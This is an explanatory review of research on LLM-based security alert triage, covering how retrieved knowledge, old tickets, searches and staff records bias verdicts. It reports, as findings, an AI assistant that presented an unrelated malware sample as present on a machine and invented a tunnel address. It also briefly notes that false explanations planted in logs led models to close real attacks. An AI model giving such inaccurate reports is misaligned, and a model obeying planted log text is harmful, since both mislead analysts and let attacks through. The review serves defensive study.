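Attackers disguise requests to websites, for example by encoding a malicious command so that it looks like random characters. Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le (2026), in *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning*, tried to teach models how an investigator reads such requests. Their prompt, CEF-Log, contains four worked examples that follow the same five steps. The model examines the requested address, decodes the data sent with it, checks the technical headers, compares the request with known types of attack, and assesses whether an ordinary user could have sent it.

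The tests used samples of 100 web requests, half of them attacks. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.59. CEF-Log left precision at 0.99 and raised recall to 0.98. An ordinary prompt needed 40 labelled examples to reach 0.96. Telling the model that it was a forensic expert, without giving it any expert knowledge, lowered recall to 0.52.

It's less clear how much of the gain came from the expert content. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without the forensic knowledge raised Gemini's recall to 0.97, although its precision fell to 0.94. The expert content made a bigger difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose recall was 0.53 with the plain prompt, 0.69 with step-by-step reasoning alone and 0.95 with CEF-Log.

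Kneip and colleagues then built a more realistic collection from the logs of a volunteer fire department's website, with some simulated attacks added. CEF-Log was about 96% accurate, but they don't report how a plain prompt performed. They also report two sets of results, apparently from the same settings, that conflict on which errors CEF-Log made. One has perfect recall and 93% precision, and the other has perfect precision and 93% recall.

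A reasoning template makes no claim about the case at hand, so it is less able than an old ticket to bias the verdict. But in four of the five steps the model looks for signs of attack, and only in the last does it look for an innocent explanation. This imbalance does little harm when half the requests are attacks, but real attacks are few among a SOC's alerts. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless requests, which is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real attacks in a SOC.

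### Queries that decide what the model sees

In the retrieval system by Cadet and colleagues, most of the expert knowledge is in the database queries. Each query searches for one kind of activity and is linked to an ATT&CK technique. For example, one counts file downloads, and another lists the user accounts that logged in from each address. The queries turn thousands of events into short summaries, and the model receives the seven summaries most relevant to each question.

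Cadet and colleagues tested the system on 17 malware infections with 129 questions, such as which machine the malware had infected. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the expected answers on average. For one infection, they also gave models as many raw log events as would fit in the prompt. Claude found 50% of the expected answers with the raw events and 100% with the summaries, while GPT-4o found 38% and 69%.

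However, only 158 of the 3,694 events fit in Claude's prompt, and they were the earliest ones, mostly from before the attack became visible. The comparison therefore shows that a model can't find evidence missing from its prompt, but it is a poor test of whether the added knowledge improved the model's reading of that evidence.

The study doesn't report precision for this comparison. Across all 17 infections, on questions with several correct answers, 107 of the 141 items Claude named matched the reference list, compared with 65 of 221 for GPT-5.2. Some of the unmatched items may have been correct, because the list included only confirmed indicators. But in one case GPT-5.2 also named ordinary Microsoft addresses as servers that might be controlling the malware.

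More summaries didn't always help. When the number rose from seven to 14, Claude's recall stayed at 94% and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 64%.

A query can also remove the crucial evidence. The system's usual filter ignored Google's cloud domains to reduce noise, but in one infection the attackers had stored their installer there, so the filter would have hidden the start of the attack. Cadet and colleagues changed the filter, and they developed the queries by checking them against known attack data. A SOC facing a new attack couldn't check its queries this way. The queries cover 16 of roughly 200 ATT&CK techniques, so an attack that used others might not appear in the summaries.

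### Records of earlier attacks

Dai, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave a model knowledge about attackers. Their system, ANANKE, stores log events from known attacks, divided into stages such as delivering a malicious file or taking control of the machine. For each stage, it also stores a description of what happened, the programs and files involved, and what probably came before and after.

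An investigation starts from an alert. The system collects the programs, files and addresses directly connected to the alert, retrieves the most similar stored stage, and prompts the model to identify which of the collected items are malicious. It then repeats the process from each item the model flags.

Dai and colleagues compared versions of the system on four attacks against single Windows machines. Without stored knowledge, the model found 99.8% of the malicious events but flagged 36.2% of the harmless ones. Simple notes on past attacks cut the false-positive rate to 6.3% and recall to 98.9%. Organising the notes by stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.2% and raised recall to 100%. If a tenth of the events were malicious, precision would be about 23% without knowledge, 64% with simple notes and 98% with the full system.

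The improvement was so large partly because the stored knowledge helped the model avoid early mistakes that lead to others. Without it, the model tended to flag Microsoft Word itself when an attack arrived in a Word document. It then followed Word's connections to other harmless programs and flagged some of those too.

The system did less well on an unfamiliar attack that injected code into a legitimate Windows program. It found 80.5% of the malicious events and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. The stored attacks might have led the model to miss steps that didn't resemble them, or it might have missed those steps anyway. Dai and colleagues don't report a run without the knowledge base that could show which explanation is right.

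Every investigation in the study also began with a real attack. Dai and colleagues argue that a false alert would produce an incomplete attack story that analysts could recognise and discard, but they didn't test this. A SOC would most need to test false alerts, because the system always retrieves the closest stored attack, even for harmless activity such as a backup.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

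Added knowledge mostly improved precision in these studies without much loss of recall. A test by Splunk, which sells SIEM software, had a less favorable result. In *Defending at Machine Speed*, Fetterman asked Llama 3 8B to classify scripts written in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, as malicious or benign. The figures are the vendor's own and cover whole scripts, not logs or alerts.

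The added knowledge was a set of labelled scripts, either six fixed examples or the closest matches from a database. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming the full 500 scripts of each kind.

| Added examples | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed malicious scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1.00 | 141 | 0 |
| Six fixed examples | 0.86 | 0.99 | 81 | 5 |
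| Two closest matches | 0.97 | 0.89 | 14 | 55 |
| Four closest matches | 0.96 | 0.89 | 19 | 55 |

With retrieval, accuracy rose from 86% to 93%, but the model went from catching every malicious script to missing about one in nine. At the Illinois centre's base rate, the same change would remove about 25,000 false alarms from every 100,000 alerts, but the model would miss about one of the ten alerts that belonged to successful attacks. A SOC that already can't keep up with its alerts might accept that more readily than a hospital worried about ransomware.

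Fetterman also trained a small specialised model on the task. It reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98, so higher precision didn't require the loss of recall.

EnrichLog's results show a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. Peng and colleagues ran a separate test on 5,181 ambiguous lines, drawn from groups of similar lines that included both faults and normal events. With Mistral, RAGLog missed no faults and raised about 1,250 false alarms, while EnrichLog raised about 170 false alarms but missed about 207 faults. EnrichLog's combined score was higher, but that score alone doesn't show the shift from false alarms to missed faults.

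The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study. Without added knowledge, it flagged every line in one supercomputer's logs, but with EnrichLog it found none of the faults. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't handle the longer prompt.

### What can be wrong in a knowledge base

All of these systems started with material their designers had reason to trust, but real threat intelligence is messier. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on threat-intelligence tasks and sorted their wrong answers into 15 kinds of failure. People defined the categories, four models did most of the sorting, and people checked the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers. Several of these failures could easily occur with the backup-server alert.

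Models sometimes link things only because a report mentions them together. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many unrelated flaws, and when a threat report named one of them, GPT-5 wrongly concluded that the same attackers had exploited them all. The report on the criminal group could cause a similar error if it mentions in passing that the group copies files with a free tool that thousands of companies use. If the company's own backup job uses that tool, a model might treat the job as the group's work.

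Attackers also reuse each other's servers and tools, so an indicator is a poor guide to who is responsible. Meng and colleagues give an example in which a security agent blamed the malware QakBot for suspicious traffic because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic came from IcedID, a different malware family. Similarly, the outside address in the backup alert might be on the threat list because of an old password-stealing campaign unrelated to the backup thieves.

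A less obvious problem arises when a SOC's threat reports come mainly from one supplier, because they will cover some products and attackers far more than others. Suppose that supplier writes mostly about break-ins to one brand of backup server. An alert about a transfer from that brand of server would retrieve many matching reports, while an alert about an identical transfer from another brand would retrieve almost none. The model could then judge the same behaviour differently depending on the brand.

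Information that was accurate when written but is now outdated can bias the verdict in either direction. An old report on the criminal group can make the transfer look worse than it is. An old asset record can make a real theft look routine if it lists the outside address as belonging to a backup provider that the company stopped using in the spring.

Added reports can also contradict each other. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, some advisories said that Microsoft's patches fully solved the problem, while others warned that attackers could still have hidden access to patched servers. Meng and colleagues found that this conflict made a system based on the model Qwen too confident in the patches. For the backup alert, one report might say that the criminal group always deletes the original backups, and another that it leaves them alone. The log records no deletion,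 which counts against the group's involvement if the first report is right but means very little if the second is. The verdict could therefore depend on which report the model relies on.

These are diagnoses made after the fact. Meng and colleagues don't report removing the suspect passage and running the same question again, so some of the wrong answers might have occurred without it. (A model can also count the same faulty claim several times when reports copy it, as the experiments on double counting showed.)

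### Old verdicts and changing rules

A SOC's tickets avoid some of these problems because they describe its own network. But a ticket records an analyst's decision, which may have been wrong, or correct under a policy that no longer applies.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict becoming outdated. Analysts escalate an alert about a malicious address, and the company then blocks that address at the edge of its network. The next alert about it is safe to close, but a model that relies on the old ticket will escalate it again. Wrongly closing an alert is more dangerous. If an analyst closed a ticket about a backup to outside storage and the company has since banned such transfers, a model that copies the old verdict will close a new alert that needs attention.

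Chen and colleagues measured this problem with real alerts from a large company's SOC. For each of four types of alert, models learned from 100 past decisions, then judged 150 later alerts. One method they tested, ACE, builds a growing list of rules from past decisions.

On alerts about suspicious programs, ACE's recall was 99% for the alerts it had learned from and 58% for later ones. The same language model without the learned rules had a recall of 77% on the later alerts. Analysts had escalated 60 of those alerts, so the rules increased the number of missed threats from about 14 to about 25. Accuracy still rose from 72% to 75%, because the rules helped the model close harmless alerts.

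ACE did better on the other four alert types. Its rules improved accuracy on all of them, but recall fell on two, rose on one and stayed perfect on the last. Past decisions contain useful knowledge, but an average over all alerts would have hidden the missed threats.

Chen and colleagues' own system, REFINE, writes a shorter set of instructions. It rejects any version that would have missed a past alert that analysts escalated, and it is designed to start again from recent decisions when performance drops. On the later alerts, its recall was 100% for three types and 81% for suspicious programs. But this caution also led the model to escalate many alerts about stolen password data that analysts had closed, so its accuracy for that type fell from 91% on the alerts it had learned from to 54% on the later ones.

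These figures can't reveal the analysts' repeated mistakes, because the analysts' decisions served as the correct answers. If an analyst closed a real attack during the test period, a model that caught it would be marked wrong. REFINE's 100% recall therefore means that it escalated everything the analysts escalated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect the company's own standards, not universal truth. Matching those standards may be enough for a company that wants consistent triage, but it doesn't show that the old verdicts were free of bias.

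### Tests with the wrong knowledge

These studies test whether good knowledge helps, and few of them deliberately add bad knowledge. Dai and colleagues came closest in a small experiment. They added between 5 and 30 records of Linux attacks to the knowledge base, then investigated attacks on Windows machines. Accuracy stayed between 99.5% and 100%.

That result is reassuring about the search, but it may not be evidence about the model. ANANKE retrieves only the single closest record, and Windows and Linux logs look so different that the Linux records probably never reached the prompt. A harder test would add records that closely resemble the activity under investigation but lead to the wrong conclusion, such as one of an attack that looks almost exactly like a scheduled backup.

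EnrichLog would be easy to test this way. A tester could reverse the labels on a few stored examples, have the model write explanations for the false labels, and count how many verdicts change on new lines that retrieve those examples. The paired-context test would also work with little change, as would a version with correct but irrelevant explanations. Separating biased retrieval from biased reading would also help.

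Stale knowledge is even easier to find, since any SOC that has changed a policy already has tickets from before the change. A tester could run new alerts through a model with the old tickets, with recent ones and with none. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they tested rules derived from old decisions, not the tickets themselves. The correct answers would again have to come from a fresh investigation.

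Most of these systems also follow a search procedure that their designers fixed in advance, so a wrong verdict is fairly easy to trace to a particular passage or query. Tracing errors is harder when an agent chooses its own searches.

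## Benchmarks of agents that gather their own context

An agent's searches determine what context it sees. It can gather accurate records that together give a one-sided picture, or conclude after a few fruitless searches that there is nothing to find.

### Five methods and a live SIEM

SIABench supplies the evidence for each case, so it doesn't test how well an agent decides what to look for. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues instead let the agent search a working SIEM. They replayed four days of logs from a public dataset that included routine activity and a multi-stage attack. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack, and the agent had to escalate or dismiss each one.

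GPT-4.1 handled every alert five times, each time with a different method of organising its searches and reasoning. The table shows the results, with some counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then an answer in one pass | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
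| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a critique and revision of the verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions, answers and a revision | 158 | 69 |

Even the best method, Direct-Prompt, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Extra computation didn't help. Self-Consistency processed more than five times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 31 more attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed the most text and had the worst results, missing 70.2% of the attack alerts.

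The five methods missed different attacks, and only 32 of the 225 were caught by all of them. At least one method caught all but 26, so the tools gave access to enough evidence for most of the attacks. The model wasn't the main obstacle either, since GPT-4.1 missed only 3.1% of the attacks when used in AIDA, a system Tsegai and colleagues designed around these findings.

### When a search finds nothing

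Tsegai and colleagues examined the record of each investigation to see what came before a wrong dismissal. The clearest pattern was that agents dismissed attack alerts far more often when all their searches came back empty. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt.

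The effect grew as more searches came back empty. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned results, but only 11.9% after two empty searches.

In this benchmark, empty searches were about as common with attacks as with harmless alerts, so they didn't justify this shift. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records and ended in dismissal made up 19% of investigations of attacks (211 of 1,125) and 18% of investigations of harmless alerts (937 of 5,110). These shares are close to the rates of empty searches, because nearly every investigation without records ended in dismissal. An empty search therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should hardly have changed the verdict.

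One reason is that a search can find nothing even when an attack happened. It may cover the wrong hour, use the wrong name for a machine or query a log that never records the activity in question. Some attacks also leave only one visible trace, the record that set off the alert. An empty search is good evidence that no attack happened only when an attack would probably have left something for that search to find.

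An empty search result can even be evidence of guilt. If an agent searches the backup schedule for a job at 02:14 and finds none, the 40 GB transfer looks more suspicious. If it searches for earlier alerts about the outside address and finds none, it has learned very little, because both a new attacker and a new backup provider would produce that result. Several empty searches may also share one mistake, such as a misspelt account name, so counting each as separate evidence repeats the double-counting error described earlier.

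Tsegai and colleagues compare the attack alerts with the harmless ones, for which finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The comparison is limited because the methods already dismissed about 97% of harmless alerts and could dismiss few more.

The trace data also can't prove that the empty results caused the wrong dismissals, because attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise anyway. A paired-context test could separate the two explanations by running the same attack alert twice, once with the records that a search would find and once with an empty result.

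One comparison suggests that retrieval matters more than the style of reasoning. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found at least one record, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. But ReAct found no records for 70 attack alerts, compared with 55 for Direct-Prompt, which helps explain why ReAct's additional searches didn't improve its results.

### Reviewing a verdict in the same context

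Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both ask the model to check its work while its earlier reasoning is still in the prompt. In both cases, the review made the results worse:

- Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts. It corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct verdicts into errors.
- Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts. It corrected 25 mistakes and turned 132 correct verdicts into errors.

About 90% of the verdicts were correct before the reviews, so reversing verdicts at random would have broken about nine for every one it fixed. Each review broke about five for every one it fixed, so both were better than chance at finding mistakes but still far from useful.

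Simple anchoring doesn't explain this result, because a model anchored on its first verdicts would have changed few of them. The two reviews also changed verdicts in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

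In Self-Refine, 74 of the 95 reversals happened without any new record. The model had usually reinterpreted what it had already read. Tsegai and colleagues suspect that the shared context caused these reversals, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same reviews in a fresh session.

### Effort before closing an alert

Wrongly closing an alert is more dangerous than wrongly escalating one, so a careful agent would investigate more before dismissing an alert. None of the five methods did this consistently. On average, they ran between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation.

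Four of the methods also averaged fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55.

This comparison mixes different kinds of alerts. Most dismissals involved harmless activity, which may have had fewer related records to find. Still, an average of less than one successful search means ReAct closed many alerts without finding anything.

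### What counted as a missed attack

In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from people probing a website, either by guessing the addresses of hidden pages or by looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Of the other five, three involved scanning for other services and two involved an intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. The benchmark's miss rates therefore provide almost no evidence about how agents handle data theft or other late stages of an attack.

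In the sample, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The agents had no way to know this, but it shows how narrow the sample is.

The alerts also record requests that the server answered with an error, so many of the requests were probably failed probes. The Illinois study counted failed attempts separately from successful attacks, and a busy SOC might choose to close alerts about failed attempts. A miss in ALERT-BENCH means that the model failed to recognise hostile activity, but that activity may not have caused harm.

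GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search better or give empty results less weight. Each method ran only once on each alert, so it is unknown how often an identical second run would have reached a different verdict. Attack alerts made up 18% of the sample, a far higher share than a SOC normally sees.

### When searching made a large difference

Searching can also help a great deal. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested four small models with and without search. Each model received an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and a short summary of the network alerts around that time. The logs came from one web server and covered either an attack or a quiet period. Each model ran 100 times on each of the two periods.

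On the attack period, none of the 400 runs without searches returned the verdict "malicious", compared with 81% to 100% of runs with searches, depending on the model. On the quiet period, only two of 400 runs with searches wrongly reported an attack, although GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" every time.

About two-thirds of the runs without searches ended in "uncertain", according to the table in Eilertsen and colleagues' paper, so these runs were less dangerous than the paper's statement that the models misjudged the attack as benign suggests. Gemma 3, however, answered "benign" in every run on both periods. For the other models, adding context mostly changed "uncertain" answers to correct ones.

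The design of the searches probably helps explain why the results were so much better than in ALERT-BENCH. The models chose mostly from prewritten queries, such as a list of the busiest addresses, which return something whenever there are any alerts. The prompt also told them to look for repeated login failures, and the attack period contained 286 failed logins for one user. Each model's success rate comes from 100 runs on this one attack, which suited the instructions, so it can't be compared directly with results on 225 different alerts.

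### A model with staff and device records

The agents in ALERT-BENCH could look up a machine, but not a person's job or working hours. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Canale gave models this kind of context in a simulated company with 200 staff and 35 log sources. Canale modelled the company on public descriptions of Google's systems and designed some of its harmless activity, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage, to resemble an attack.

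Ordinary software first combined weak signs of trouble into alerts about particular people, devices and programs. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and the matching records, which included a person's role, team, usual working hours and on-call status, or whether a device was in the company's inventory. If the model labeled an alert "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

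The main test covered 73 attacks over a day and a half, and 39 of them had set off at least one alert. The table shows how many of those 39 still had an open alert after the model's decisions. Some counts are calculated from rounded rates.

| Setup | Attacks still visible (of 39) | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with records | 22 | 2.7 |
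| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without records | 15 | About 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, own searches | 34 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 4, with records | 27 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, own searches | 30 | 9.3 |

With the records, both models closed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks (31%), and Flash-Lite did so for 17 (44%). One attack often sets off several alerts, so the share of alerts closed can differ from the share of attacks missed entirely. Flash-Lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack (53%), but some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

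Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so invented evidence did not cause their errors. For real attacks, more than half of the events they cited were part of the attack, but the models still drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Taking the records away

The runs without records come close to a paired-context test, since Flash-Lite judged the same alerts with and without the staff and device information. Without it, false alarms did not change, but the model missed about seven more attacks. This is evidence that identity context can improve triage. For example, whether a login at 03:00 is unusual depends on when that person normally works.

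The result is less informative about bias because Canale reports totals, not how many verdicts changed in each direction. Seven more visible attacks could mean that the records kept seven visible, or that they kept ten visible and hid three others by supplying an innocent explanation, such as an engineer being on call. The test also removed all the records together, so it can't separate the effect of someone's role from the effect of their working hours. Random variation is less likely to explain the difference, because repeating a triage run without changes produced the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

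The simulated records were also complete and correct, so the test can't show how the model would handle outdated ones.

Another of Canale's experiments withheld records from the software that creates the alerts. Without the device inventory, the software couldn't connect people with their devices, and false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day while the share of attacks found stayed the same. When the language model lacked context, it instead overlooked more attacks.

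When the models chose their own searches instead of receiving prepared context, they kept more attacks visible but let through more false alarms. Flash-Lite kept 34 attacks visible instead of 22, but its false alarms rose about sevenfold. It may have become better at spotting attacks or just less likely to close anything. The change was smaller for Gemini 4.

The wording of the prompt may have led the models to close too many alerts. It described suspicious-looking legitimate activity as common and listed examples, including on-call engineers, nightly backups and travel, but did not list ways an attack can look routine. Experiments on program code found that such wording can shift verdicts in one direction, but none of Canale's triage tests varied the wording.

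False explanations written into logged fields also made the models close more attacks. Planted text in logs is a known problem for language models. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied it across several commercial models in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*.

All these figures depend on the simulation. It had about 49 attacks a day among 200 staff, far more than a real company would face, and every log source an investigator could want. Canale also ran the alerting software, without a language model, on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the software found intruder activity only once. The share of attacks that a model would hide in a real SOC could be above or below the simulation's 31% to 44%.

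### Suspicious names and sequences

The more serious problem in ALERT-BENCH and the simulation was that models dismissed attacks, but in another benchmark, AuditBench, models were too suspicious. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios from Windows and Linux machines in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. The models analyzed audit logs, which record low-level actions such as a program opening a file or connecting to another machine.

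The models received all the log lines for a scenario, divided into blocks small enough to fit in a prompt, and did no searching. This rules out empty searches and shows what models do when they have definitely been given the relevant lines.

On scenarios from a large public dataset, all five models flagged all five attacks in the triage task. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also flagged 12 of the 145 harmless blocks, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 24, and the two Gemini 2.5 models flagged 115 and 116. The Gemini models' perfect detection is not very impressive, because a model got credit for an attack if it flagged any block in the scenario, and a model that flagged 80% of blocks at random would almost always succeed.

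Most false alarms came from only one or two models, but 19 came from four or more. Anand and colleagues read the models' explanations for these 19 cases. In 18, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. In 17, they relied on the sequence of events, such as one program starting another, and sometimes on how much happened in a short time.

In one case, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". GPT-5 inferred from the file's name that it deleted archived security logs, which intruders sometimes do to hide their tracks. The suspicion was reasonable, but administrators also delete old logs to free up space, and the dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless. A file's name doesn't prove what the file does, and how strongly it suggests an attack depends on how often the organisation's own staff use similar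 names, which the models could not know.

These explanations may not reveal what caused the verdicts. Anand and colleagues also don't report how often the models mentioned names and sequences when they correctly identified an attack. If the models did so just as often, relying on names would be a general tendency that sometimes leads to errors, not a special cause of false alarms. Renaming "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat" to something innocuous and rerunning the same logs would show how much the name mattered.

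Four of the 19 shared false alarms were hard to judge without outside context. They included someone turning off system integrity checks and someone changing Outlook's spam settings. Either could be an attack or approved maintenance, and a change ticket might show which. Anand and colleagues kept the dataset's "harmless" labels but acknowledge that some security teams would treat these cases differently.

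The format of the logs had a large effect on which harmless events the models flagged as suspicious. For some scenarios, the models received both the original logs and a compact version that listed each action as a link between two items, such as a program and a file. The two versions together produced 75 false alarms, only one of which appeared in both. The compact version leaves out some detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing, and some of the difference could be random variation.

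Adding general knowledge to the prompt reduced false alarms in several tasks. A revised prompt described attackers' methods in more detail and named common harmless activity, such as the creation of temporary files. On the compact logs, the revised prompt improved four models' overall scores for finding data theft, but on the triage task it improved Llama 4 Maverick's performance and worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The researchers wrote the revised prompt after reviewing false alarms from some of the same scenarios, so the gains could be smaller on logs they had not seen.

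## What happens when analysts work with the model's findings

Benchmarks score a model's verdict on its own, but in many SOCs an analyst reads the model's findings before closing an alert. This protects against the model's mistakes only if the analyst notices them, which automation bias makes less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed gave over-reliance the highest risk rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let attacks through. A few admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. The practitioners were much less interested in bias in the model itself, and many dismissed it outright. But the two risks are connected, because a biased verdict does most of its damage when an analyst accepts it.

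### An assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence from real work. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral students joined as analysts, worked regular shifts and built an assistant for their own work. The assistant is an agent that runs on the SOC's own hardware and can read records but can't change anything. Given a ticket, it checks outside addresses against reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine involved and looks up the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation.

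During the last four months, other experienced analysts could also use the assistant on any alerts they chose. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets in the study, though three of the six handled 100 of these. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%), so they accepted the assistant's account of the evidence more readily than its conclusions. The table compares the verdicts, with some counts calculated from the published totals.

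| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the model's verdicts, 34 of them towards "harmless". They kept all 38 harmless verdicts. Perhaps all 38 were correct, since most alerts are harmless, but over-reliance on the model would produce the same pattern. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the analysts had seen the model's drafts and nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently. For the same reason, the 67% measures how often analysts agreed with the model, not how often the model was correct.

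### A malware sample that was never on the machine

In seven tickets, the assistant labeled the alert "malicious" but the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these labels a clear error.

A Windows machine had contacted a public website that shows visitors their IP address. The site is harmless, but a detection rule flags such visits because some data-stealing malware uses these sites to report a victim's address. The alert's reference notes linked to a page about one such malware sample on VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus results. The link was only documentation, and nothing connected the sample to this machine.

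The assistant looked up the sample's hash on VirusTotal anyway, then reported the sample as if it had been on the machine. It named the malware and wrote that the machine's traffic matched the malware's behaviour, even though it wrote in the same draft that a search had found no matching program activity on the machine. A wrong finding like this casts suspicion on the machine's owner.

The error is a clear case of contextual bias outside the laboratory. If the rule attaches the same link to every alert it raises, the link has a likelihood ratio of 1. The VirusTotal lookup added no evidence either, because it would identify the sample as malware whether or not the sample had ever been on this machine.

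The malware case also shows a limit of the screenshots that persuaded analysts to use the assistant. Analysts had used it on only three tickets in about four weeks when the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it looked up. In the last four weeks of the measured period, they used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot proves that a lookup returned a certain result, which helps guard against invented evidence. But in this case, it would have shown a real malware report. To catch the error, the analyst had to notice that nothing linked the report to the machine.

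Banstola and colleagues regard the other six disagreements as judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that matched known attack patterns but came from cloud-provider addresses with no bad reputation. The assistant called this traffic malicious, and the analysts closed the tickets because the firewall had stopped it. Both positions are defensible because the traffic may have been hostile even if no one needed to act.

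### Fifteen tunnels and a missing base rate

The assistant could also have too little context. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as harmless, 15 came from a single rule, which detects the default web addresses of Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel lets outsiders reach a machine that has no public address of its own. Students use tunnels for personal projects, but attackers also use them to control machines they have broken into.

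Banstola and colleagues reproduce one of these alerts in redacted form. It names an attacker group that uses such tunnels, links to research about tunnel abuse, and includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. An alert like this gives the assistant a reason to be suspicious but no information about how often tunnels on this network are innocent. But the analysts knew that students ran their own devices and that tunnels were ordinary. Banstola and colleagues describe the assistant's problem as "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure", and "uncertain" was a sensible verdict given the information it had.

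The base rate can justify closing most tunnel alerts, but it can't show that a particular tunnel was harmless. Suppose that 1 in 200 tunnel alerts on this network is an attack. Closing any one alert is right 99.5% of the time, but there is about a 7% chance that a group of 15 includes at least one attack. The analysts could also misjudge what is normal, just as unaided forensic examiners can make mistakes. If they usually close tunnel alerts without contacting the owner, they can't know from experience how many were attacks.

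Local knowledge can also be too broad. One analyst told the assistant that everything ending in the university's domain name was not malicious. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would miss a hacked university server, whose name would have the same ending.

In another tunnel ticket, the assistant listed a tunnel address as a suspicious indicator, although the address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It had the usual format of a tunnel address, so it looked like a real finding. The analyst learned that the assistant had made it up only by asking where it had come from. Analysts sent follow-up messages in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

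### What the closing report leaves out

In 26 tickets, apparently the same 26 that appear in the table, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as harmless. Closing the alert may often have been the right decision, because the analyst had information that the assistant lacked.

An analyst's verdict can make the filed report misleading. The report may contain the assistant's evidence followed by a verdict of "harmless", even though the assistant had rated that evidence inconclusive. Unless the analyst explains the verdict, later readers will assume it was based on that evidence, when it was actually based on the analyst's knowledge of the network or perhaps a guess.

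If one of the tunnels later turned out to belong to an intruder, investigators would want to reopen the tickets with the weakest evidence first, but the reports no longer show which ones those are. Banstola and colleagues kept the assistant's logs, but the SOC's staff and managers cannot access them.

The missing uncertainty can also mislead a model that retrieves these tickets later. If the reports don't mention that the tunnels were on student devices, the model might judge a tunnel from the payroll server harmless too, even though students' habits wouldn't explain it. A short note such as "student laptop, tunnels common here, owner not contacted" would preserve both the reason for the verdict and the remaining doubt.

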